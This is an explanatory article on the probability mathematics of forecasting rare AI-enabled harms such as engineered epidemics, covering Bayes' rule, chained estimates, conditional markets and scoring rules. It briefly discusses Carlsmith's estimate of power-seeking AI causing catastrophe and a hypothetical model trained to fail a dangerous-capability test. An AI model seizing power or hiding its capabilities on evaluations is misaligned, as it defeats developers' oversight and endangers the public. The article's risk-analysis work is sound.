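# Forecasting rare AI-enabled harms from warning signs: calibration and conditional-probability errors

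## What is being forecast, and the probability needed to follow it

A forecast of a rare AI-enabled harm is an estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will help cause a large harm, such as an epidemic or a major cyberattack, within a stated period. "Rare" means that forecasters put the yearly probability at a few per cent or less. They usually work from a warning sign, which is any observation (a test score, an incident, a new capability) that they think changes the probability.

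In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% given that an AI system had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

### Who asks, and what they decide

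AI companies need to know how likely harm is because they have to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, founded its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, for example in biology that could assist with dangerous weapons. Such a commitment need not include a probability, but it makes sense only if the capability raises the risk enough to justify the stricter safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explicitly states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from biological and similar weapons, and from loss of control over a model. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the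 model without further measures.

OpenAI wrote that framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would give forecasts a more direct legal role. He argues that a demonstrated capability may be a poor proxy for danger, or may come to light only after the dangerous step has happened. He proposes that AI models with access to a company's code and research notes forecast specified disasters, and that a regulator intervene, most naturally by pausing development, when the probability passes a threshold. He doesn't set the threshold, but says a 10% risk of extinction within a year would call for immediate action.

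Research institutes supply many of the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and superforecasters, the latter being generalists who forecast accurately in past tournaments. It now also runs a dashboard, introduced in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), where language models answer the questions.

Small probabilities matter in these decisions because the harms are so large. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case where, with AI, the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points, and a study of operational risk also finds significant effects. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year (the probability multiplied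 by the death toll).

### Pinning down the event

Two forecasts are comparable only if they concern the same event, and very often they do not. Abaluck lists five things that a conditional question has to fix:

- the condition;
- the outcome and its severity;
- the date by which it must happen;
- the population or region;
- the causal role of the AI model.

In his own example, OpenAI releases a future model, "GPT-7", before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast is the probability that, by June 2029, access to that model will have contributed substantially to a biological incident with at least a million deaths anywhere in the world.

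By this standard, the opening question is loose about causes because it covers any human-caused epidemic, whether or not AI was involved. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* and counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. A laboratory leak with no AI involvement would therefore qualify, so some of a 0.3% estimate on that wording is not AI risk. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* requires an engineered organism, so the escape of an unmodified virus would not count.

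Severity thresholds vary even more. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. A summary of the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, shows that either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Including financial losses must explain some of the gap between these estimates and figures below 1%, and perhaps a good deal of it.

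Whether an event counts as rare also depends on the period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Over the twenty-four and a half years from the survey, that is equivalent to a constant chance of just under 4% a year, which is still roughly at the edge of "rare".

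### Bayes' rule

Let H be the harm and S the warning sign. The base rate, P(H), is how often the harm occurs in comparable periods, whether or not the sign appears. For most AI-enabled harms, nobody can count this, so the 0.3% in the opening example is a judgement used in place of a measured frequency.

The conditional probability P(H|S) is the probability of the harm given that the sign has appeared. It does not imply that the sign causes the harm. If AI systems master a hard virology test early, AI is probably advancing quickly in other areas too, and P(H|S) includes the effect of those advances on the risk. For the same reason, it does not measure what a regulator would achieve with a new rule. Abaluck concedes that how the risk would change under a given intervention is more useful for a decision, but that this depends heavily on the details of the intervention.

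The likelihood ratio, P(S|H) divided by P(S|not H), measures how strongly the sign S bears on whether the harm H will occur. It is how many times more probable the sign is if the harm is coming than if it is not. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way and should not change the estimate.

Bayes' rule connects these quantities. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

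odds(H|S) = odds(H) × P(S|H) / P(S|not H)

If the base rate is 0.3% and the likelihood ratio is 5, the starting odds are 0.003 / 0.997, or 0.00301. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 0.01505. Dividing the odds by one plus themselves converts them back to a probability of 0.01505 / 1.01505 = 0.0148, or about 1.5%. Multiplying 0.3% by 5 directly gives nearly the same result, because odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are this small. This shortcut fails for common events. With a base rate of 30% and the same likelihood ratio, the correct probability is 68%, but direct multiplication gives an impossible 150%.

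Counts make the rule easier to see. Suppose, for illustration, that the sign is present in 50% of years with an epidemic and 10% of years without one, which makes the likelihood ratio 5. Over 100,000 hypothetical years with a base rate of 0.3%, the counts are as follows.

| | Epidemic | No epidemic | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 150 | 9,970 | 10,120 |
| Sign absent | 150 | 89,730 | 89,880 |
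| All years | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,120 years with the sign, 150 have an epidemic, which is the same 1.5%. The sign raises the risk fivefold, but more than 98% of the years with it have no epidemic.

The arithmetic is easy, but the likelihood ratio is hard to estimate from a test score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a direct mapping from a model's capabilities to risk as desirable but not feasible, because the dynamics between them are too complex, and relies on expert estimates instead. The size of an effect does not give the ratio either. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a laboratory trial in which 25% of novices with access to language models completed the core tasks, against 5% of novices with only the internet. That is a fivefold uplift, or increase in what people can do when given access to an AI system. The forecasters'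 median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. They evidently thought that an outbreak depends on much besides novices' laboratory skill.

### The law of total probability

A forecaster who gives a probability with the sign and another without it has also committed to an overall probability, by the law of total probability:

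P(H) = P(H|S)P(S) + P(H|not S)P(not S)

P(H) is the overall probability of the harm, before anyone knows whether the sign will appear. P(S) is the probability that the sign appears, and P(H|S) is the probability of the harm if it does. Multiplying these two gives the probability that both the sign and the harm occur. P(not S) is the probability that the sign does not appear, and P(H|not S) is the probability of the harm in that case. Their product is the rest of the total risk. In the table, the years with the sign contribute 150 epidemics in 100,000 years, or 0.15%, and the years without it contribute another 0.15%, which brings the total to 0.3%.

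The overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the sign, so it lies between them. If seeing the sign would raise the estimate, not seeing it must lower it, here from 0.3% to 0.17% (150 epidemics in the 89,880 years without the sign).

The law also limits how likely the sign can be. A person who puts P(H) at 0.3% and P(H|S) at 1.5% cannot put P(S) above 20%, because at 20% the years with the sign already account for the whole 0.3%. Someone who thinks the sign has a 50% chance of appearing must change at least one of the other two numbers.

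Once the sign has appeared, P(S) is 1 and the second half of the formula drops out. This has happened for the virology test. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists as of April 2025. Anyone who had sincerely answered 0.3% and 1.5% should then have moved to 1.5%, unless other evidence lowered the estimate.

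### Why rarity makes the task hard

Past cases are few and come from a world without capable AI systems, so it is unclear how comparable they are. Feedback is also slow. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" learns the outcome the next day and can check hundreds of such forecasts in a year. Someone who puts the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.3% will most likely see none for decades, and so will a colleague who says 0.03%. Ten years without an epidemic hardly help to decide between yearly risks of 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%, because the probability of such a decade is 99.7%, 97% and 74% respectively.

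Estimates vary widely because there is so little to correct them. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, where the median was again 0.3%, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a forecasting tournament, the median estimate for human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts. All of these numbers feel like "very unlikely", but a policy that is worthwhile at 1% may be absurd at 0.005%.

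Verbal ratings don't show how far apart two probabilities are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". From the labels alone, the estimate could have doubled or risen twentyfold.

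### Matching the world and matching each other

Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 1% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 1% probability should happen. It is a property of a whole record of forecasts, so a single estimate for 2028 cannot be well or badly calibrated by itself. Scoring forecasts requires outcomes, and rare harms provide almost none. Abaluck proposes testing the same forecasters on things that happen more often, such as model release dates, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster. This is sensible, but it assumes that skill at ordinary probabilities carries over to very small ones, which a good record on release dates does not establish.

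A set of probabilities is coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, whatever happens later. The 20% limit on P(S) is a coherence condition, so anyone can check it as soon as a forecaster writes the numbers down. The check must use one person's answers. Different experts may give the median answer to different questions, so a panel's medians can be incoherent even if every member is coherent.

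A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Suppose one analyst puts the probability of the sign at 10%, and the probability of the harm at 1.5% with the sign and 0.17% without it, for a total of about 0.3%. Another analyst also puts the sign at 10% but makes both conditional probabilities ten times as large, for a total of about 3%. Both sets of numbers obey the law of total probability, so checking them for consistency cannot show which analyst is nearer the truth. But an incoherent set must contain at least one wrong number, even if the harm never occurs and nobody learns which number it was.

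## How conditional estimates go wrong: the errors and their arithmetic

Simple arithmetic is enough to find many of the mistakes in a conditional estimate. It doesn't catch the others, because the numbers are consistent with each other but the forecaster has answered a different question from the one the decision-maker asked.

### Reading the sign backwards

Suppose a warning sign is present in 90% of the years that precede a harm and in 30% of other years. If the base rate of the harm is 0.3%, then 300 of every 100,000 years precede it, and the sign is present in 270 of those. The sign is also present in 29,910 of the other 99,700 years. The probability of the harm given the sign, P(H|S), is therefore 270 / 30,180, or about 0.9%. A forecaster who sees the sign and concludes that the harm is 90% likely has confused P(H|S) with P(S|H), the probability of the sign given the harm.

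Base-rate neglect is a similar error. A forecaster may correctly judge that the sign is three times as common before the harm as at other times, but treat that ratio as three-to-one odds of harm and estimate a 75% probability. That estimate would be right only if harm and no harm had been equally likely before the sign appeared.

It is easy to mistake P(S|H) for P(H|S) after a disaster, when investigators search the record and find the sign. Their findings tell them something about P(S|H), but nobody investigates the years in which the sign appeared and nothing happened. Forecasters therefore need to know how often the sign appears in harmless years. If it appears in 30% of them, seeing it cannot raise the probability of a harm with a 0.3% base rate above about 1%, even if the sign precedes every case. For the harm to become as likely as not, a sign that precedes 90% of cases would have to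 appear in only about one harmless year in 370.

### Totals that do not add up

The 20% limit on P(S), for someone who puts P(H) at 0.3% and P(H|S) at 1.5%, follows from the law of total probability. The term for years without the sign, P(H|not S)P(not S), cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives

P(H) ≥ P(H|S)P(S)

and dividing by P(H|S) gives

P(S) ≤ P(H) / P(H|S)

This limit is generous, because it allows the risk to vanish completely when the sign is absent. A forecaster who also states the risk without the sign has no freedom left over P(S):

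P(S) = [P(H) − P(H|not S)] / [P(H|S) − P(H|not S)]

If the risk without the sign is 0.2%, P(S) must be 0.1 / 1.3, or about 8%. If the same forecaster thinks the sign has an even chance of appearing, the two conditional probabilities imply a total risk of 0.85%, nearly three times the forecaster's original 0.3%.

Forecasting sites now collect the numbers needed for this check. Metaculus, which gathers public forecasts, introduced paired questions in *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs*. In its example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if Bing took more than 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it did not. Their overall forecast for Alphabet must then lie between 44% and 56%, and an overall forecast of 47% would imply a 25% chance that Bing passes 5%. Ought, a research organisation,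 posted a series of such pairs on the site and gave this consistency test as one of its reasons.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Two warning signs that each have a likelihood ratio of 5 multiply the odds by 25 if they are independent. A base rate of 0.3% then becomes 7%. If the second sign repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same test result, it adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at the 1.5% given by the first sign alone.

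Most pairs of signs fall somewhere between. For anyone who already knows about the first sign, S1, the likelihood ratio of the second is

P(S2|S1 and H) / P(S2|S1 and not H)

Suppose that, among years with the first sign, the second sign appears in 90% of those that lead to the harm and 60% of those that do not. The second sign's likelihood ratio is then 1.5, however high it was when the sign was considered alone, and the estimate rises from 1.5% to 2.2%.

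High scores on different AI tests are a common case of this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed AI models' scores on twelve standard tests (benchmarks) from a public leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with a score on all twelve, every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. A single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Both analyses used data from the same leaderboard operator, Artificial Analysis, so treating them as two independent confirmations would itself be double counting.

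Newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, and release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor that Zhu extracted. Reports that a new model has set one record in science and another in coding may therefore reflect the same fact, that the model is stronger overall. A second test can still add some information. When Zhu predicted models' scores on tests of paid professional work from their other scores, using several dimensions was slightly more accurate than using one with the linear methods that fitted best, but less accurate with methods based on decision trees.

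These correlations are a good reason to start the second ratio near 1 and to ask for an argument before raising it, but none of them is itself a likelihood ratio, because the data contain no harms.

The base rate may also already reflect the evidence, which the analyst then counts twice. An expert surveyed after AI has matched the top virologists has presumably taken that result into account. If an analyst uses the expert's 1.5% as a base rate and multiplies the odds by 5 for the virology result, the estimate rises to 7% with no new evidence. Before applying any likelihood ratio, the analyst has to establish what the expert knew when giving the base rate.

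### Multiplying a chain of steps

Many estimates split a harm into steps that must all happen. An attacker might have to obtain a pathogen, grow it, make it stable, release it and escape detection until it spreads. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success, the product is about 3%.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

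An attacker who has already obtained and grown a pathogen is more capable than most people who might try. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other four has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is about 20%. The two analysts' answers differ by a factor of more than six, though they list the same steps.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that such chains make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at 2%. When Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't adjust each probability for the success of the earlier steps, or they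 adjust it too little. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities like 95%, so every added step lowers the product too much.

One election is weak evidence for a general tendency, and events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Commenters under the post objected that Yudkowsky had unfairly discredited a sound method, and one recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time. The formula is an identity of probability theory, so any error must come from the list of steps or the probabilities assigned to them.

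In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) used this method while taking the criticism of it seriously. He estimated the probability that AI systems pursuing power against their developers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He assigned his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. The first premise was that sufficiently capable systems would be feasible, and the last was that the permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that bypass one of the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

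Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. This is weaker support than it looks, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent. With low and high values for the six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, so the number of premises may matter less than his uncertainty about each one. He fairly defends long chains on the grounds that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go right or wrong.

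A panel of superforecasters later assessed the same six premises, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their median probability that all six were true was 1%, while the product of their medians for the separate premises was about 0.2%. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction, but multiplying medians can produce one even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people consider a harm with two steps. The first gives the steps 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their probabilities for the harm are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%. Testing for the error requires comparing each person's product with their own direct estimate.

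The opposite criticism is that a detailed story makes an outcome seem more likely than it is. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus criticizes a widely read account of how advanced AI might develop on these grounds. He allows a very small chance that events will follow the account exactly, and cites the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's "Linda" problem, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that covers it. Adding details can only lower a story's probability. If each of ten details has a 90% chance of being right, given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

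Marcus's charge applies to one exact sequence of events, but most people who worry about a catastrophe care about its total probability across all routes. Long lists of routes bias that total upward. A forecaster who lists ten independent routes to an epidemic, and is reluctant to give any of them less than 1%, reaches a total of nearly 10%. For rare harms, this is at least as serious a danger as the small product that comes from multiplying the probabilities in a long chain.

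Forecasters can guard against both errors by estimating the probability of the outcome directly before building the chain, then comparing the two answers. If the answers differ, a forecaster can look for the step responsible, and can start by imagining, for each step, that all the earlier ones have happened.

### Mixing up periods

If the yearly probability p stays the same, the probability of at least one event in n years is

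1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance of a year without the harm, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of n such years in a row.

| Yearly probability | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 14% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% | 39% |
| 3% | 26% | 53% | 78% |

Multiplying the yearly figure by the number of years is nearly correct in the top row, where it gives 15% instead of 14% after 50 years, but in the bottom row it gives an impossible 150%. The formula for converting a probability P over n years to a yearly one is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The MIT survey used 10% within five years as a cut-off, which is equivalent to about 2.1% a year.

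A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption when the technology is changing fast. Suppose the risk is 0.3% this year and doubles every year, reaching 4.8% in the fifth. The five-year total is 9%, compared with 1.5% if the risk stayed at 0.3%. An analyst who uses the formula to convert that 9% back to a yearly risk gets 1.9%, which is about six times the true risk in the first year and less than half the true risk in the last.

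Uncertainty about the rate causes a less obvious error. If a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.03% or 3%, the average is about 1.5%, and compounding that over 50 years gives a 53% chance of the harm. Compounding each rate separately and then averaging the results gives 40%. The second answer is correct because each year without the harm makes the lower rate more likely, so the forecaster should estimate a lower risk for later years than for the first.

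Sound forecasts can also look inconsistent when they cover different periods. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In answer to supplementary questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. If the 6% had also ended in 2070, the forecasts would be inconsistent, because the 1% total can't be smaller than one of its parts. But the extra risk could fall between 2070 and 2200.

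### Observing the sign and bringing it about

P(H|S) is the right probability for someone who observes S. Someone deciding whether to bring S about needs P(H|do(S)), the probability of the harm if an outside choice produces S. A low score on a virology test is reassuring because a model that lacks the knowledge will usually fail. If a company trains a capable model to fail the test, the score drops, but the danger may not change.

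The two probabilities can even change in opposite directions. Suppose an AI company pauses a release when its staff detect signs of danger, and a pause always halves the risk of an epidemic. One year in ten is dangerous, and the company pauses in 80% of dangerous years but only 5% of ordinary ones.

| | Risk in a dangerous year | Risk in an ordinary year | Average over years when the company made this choice | Average if it made this choice every year |
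|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1% | 0.05% | 0.66% | 0.145% |
| No pause | 2% | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.29% |

An outsider who compares years with and without a pause sees risks of 0.66% and 0.14%, and might conclude that pausing more than quadruples the risk. The difference arises entirely because pauses are concentrated in the dangerous years. The last column corrects for this by giving dangerous and ordinary years their true weights of 10% and 90% in both rows. An analyst can make this correction only after identifying the danger that drives the company's choice, and often only the company knows about it.

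Prediction markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition does not occur. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing by such markets, an idea he calls futarchy, in which a government would take whichever action has the best price. The blogger Dynomight replied in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that the prices are only conditional probabilities. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of a market on nuclear war if the American president enforces a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of direct combat with Russia and traders' inference that a president who gave such an order is probably inclined to take other risks.

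The problem can remain even if the market itself makes the decision. Dynomight's example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59% probability, or always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. A trader should pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads. If others find out that B always lands tails, its price falls and the trader gets a refund; if they find out that it always lands heads, the bet wins. Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts removes the problem as long as the market cancels bets below some price.

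In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before the decision is made. His remedies are to announce the decision just before making it and to let people with inside information trade. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds a third, which is to commit to rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to decide. Prices conditional on that roll measure the effect of the choice, because nothing anyone knows about the danger can influence the coin.

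*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that randomising sometimes forces the decision-maker to take an option that the experts forecast to be worse. With Hanson's dice, this would happen about once in 72 decisions. That may be tolerable for choosing a chief executive, but it is hard to imagine a regulator releasing a dangerous model at random to keep a market's prices accurate. Hanson's other two remedies are more promising for AI, but a company's private test results may keep arriving until the day of release, and the company would have to let its own staff bet.

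Dynomight still wants more conditional markets but would treat them as observational statistics, which seems right for conditional forecasts of any kind. The 12-point gap in the Bing example could arise because the same advances in AI search help Bing and hurt Google, although Metaculus presents its conditional pairs as a step towards measuring the impact of events and policies. Ought acknowledges that it is difficult to tell where the causality comes from. A forecaster can test a conditional estimate by asking whether it would be the same if a coin toss, rather than the usual decision-makers, had settled whether S happened.

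### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can prompt action that changes the risk it estimates. Suppose the yearly risk of a large cyberattack is 3% if a government does nothing and 0.3% if it tightens its defences, and the government acts whenever the official forecast is above 1%. Any forecast above 1% leads to a risk of 0.3%, and any lower forecast leaves the risk at 3%, so no number the forecaster publishes can be correct.

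In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij define a correct forecast as one that equals the probability of the outcome once the forecast has been published. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes it incorrect. In their Covid-19 example, a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents the cases.

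No published forecast can be correct in this case because the government acts at a sharp threshold. A comment under *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that when the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, at least one forecast will still be accurate after the response. If the government cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points for every 0.1 points in the published forecast, a forecast of 1% would reduce the risk from 3% to exactly 1%. An exaggerated forecast of 1.3% would be less accurate but would reduce the risk to 0.4%. The post suggests that climate scientists face this choice between accuracy and usefulness when they speak in public, because a forecast that allowed for society's response might weaken the worry that drives the response.

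It is difficult to establish how strongly forecasts affect events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how, on the prediction market Polymarket, the odds of Joe Biden withdrawing from the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his June debate to around 50% by the following day. Donors, party figures and journalists used these odds when judging whether he was still viable. The paper concedes that the evidence cannot settle whether the odds hastened his withdrawal.

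The usual solution is to forecast the risk separately for each response. In the cyberattack example, the forecaster publishes 3% without new defences and 0.3% with them, and both numbers remain correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response named in the condition. If the forecast also leads private firms to improve their security, the condition must include those improvements. Their standard case also requires that nothing else influence both the response and the outcome. That requirement fails if the government tightens its defences because its spies report a coming attack, which is the same problem as the company that pauses in dangerous years. Even when these requirements are met, the usual scoring rules can reward an incorrect forecast.

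This matters for Abaluck's proposal that a regulator pause AI development when a forecast passes a threshold. If the forecasting models account for the pause, they should lower their estimates, which may then never reach the threshold. They would have to forecast the risk assuming that the regulator does not intervene. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that unstated assumptions like this may also explain part of the wide disagreement about AI risk. One person may assume strict regulation and another none, but each gives only a single number.

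### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation that puts a risk at one in a million gives the probability of the harm if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the law of total probability to this condition. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound,

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the risk is one in a million if the argument is sound and one in a thousand if it is flawed, and the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. The flawed case contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, and the sound case contributes 0.99 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so refining the calculation further would hardly change the total.

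Flaws of this kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong roughly 1–2% of the times they give a drug. Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the US, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly probability of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their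 corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger was real.

When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument pushes the total up, because almost any other value is larger. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that an error could just as easily have made the estimate too high, which they agree is true in general. To the objection that every argument has possible flaws, which would make every risk unacceptable, they answer that independent arguments help. If a second argument supports the one-in-a-million figure, and each has a separate 1% chance of failing, both fail together only once in 10,000 times. If the risk when both fail is still one in a thousand, the total falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Two arguments that share a data source or a model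 offer much less protection, as do two correlated test scores, because the same flaw can affect both.

Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A) is the hardest part of the method to estimate. A reasonable default is the probability one would have given without the argument, since a flawed argument is no evidence either way. If an AI company's safety case lowers the estimated risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to one in a million, and has a 1% chance of being flawed, this default gives a total risk of 31 in a million. The formula also gives a lower limit, P(X) ≥ P(X|not A)P(not A), which has the same form as the inequality behind the bound on P(S). Anyone who claims an overall risk of one in a million, with a 1% chance of a flaw, must also claim that the risk would be at most one in 10,000 if the safety case were flawed.

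A small chance of error makes little difference to estimates nearer 0.3%, and correcting for it can raise or lower them. But arguments about AI are probably much less reliable than arguments in physics. If a 0.3% estimate has a 20% chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the risk is 2% if the argument is flawed, the total risk is 0.64%. If the risk with a flawed argument is instead 0.1%, the total is 0.26%.

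## How forecasts of rare events can be scored, and where scoring fails

Checking whether forecasts are accurate requires outcomes and a rule for scoring forecasts against them. Consistent arithmetic and an allowance for flawed arguments are not enough. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Simple accuracy, which counts a forecast as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%, fails this test. In a year without the harm, forecasts of 0.3% and 40% both count as correct, so a forecaster is not penalized for confusing them.

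### Three formulas

Let q be the stated probability of the harm and y the outcome, coded 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference, and lower is better:

Brier score = (q − y)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, so that lower is again better, it is

−ln(q) if the harm occurs, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not.

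Both rules are proper. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The avoidable part of the expected logarithmic penalty is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is also zero only when q equals p.

The two rules penalize the same error by different amounts. Suppose the true yearly risk is 1.5% and a forecaster says 0.3%, as someone who ignored the virology test might. The avoidable Brier penalty is 0.012², or 0.00014. The avoidable logarithmic penalty is 0.015 × ln(5) + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.997), or about 0.012. The table gives the full scores for this forecast and three others.

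| Forecast | Brier, no harm | Brier, harm | Brier, expected at a true risk of 1.5% | Log penalty, no harm | Log penalty, harm | Log penalty, expected at a true risk of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0150 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 | 0.0149 | 0.003 | 5.81 | 0.090 |
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 | 0.0148 | 0.015 | 4.20 | 0.078 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.0160 | 0.051 | 3.00 | 0.095 |

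Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for an inaccurate forecast depends only on the absolute gap between the forecast and the true probability. Forecasting 0.3% when the true probability is 1.5% adds the same expected penalty as forecasting 48.8% when it is 50%, although the first forecast is too low by a factor of five. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 40 times as much expected penalty as the second.

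A forecast of zero risk can therefore get a respectable Brier score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that when the true risk is below 50%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true risk. In the table, 0% beats 5%. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example, in which zero beats 25% when the true risk is 10%, and concludes that nobody should trust the Brier score to choose between two forecasts. That conclusion is too strong. A proper rule guarantees that the true probability scores best on average, but it doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts is worse, because that depends on how people will use them.

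If people take a precaution whenever the forecast exceeds their own threshold, an error harms only those whose threshold lies between the forecast and the truth. The Brier score in effect weights all thresholds from 0% to 100% equally, while the logarithmic score gives a 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold. Precautions against a catastrophe are often worthwhile at a probability of 1% or less, so the logarithmic score is usually the better choice for rare harms. Serafini and colleagues also suggest it for alarm systems, where overconfidence may lead to deaths.

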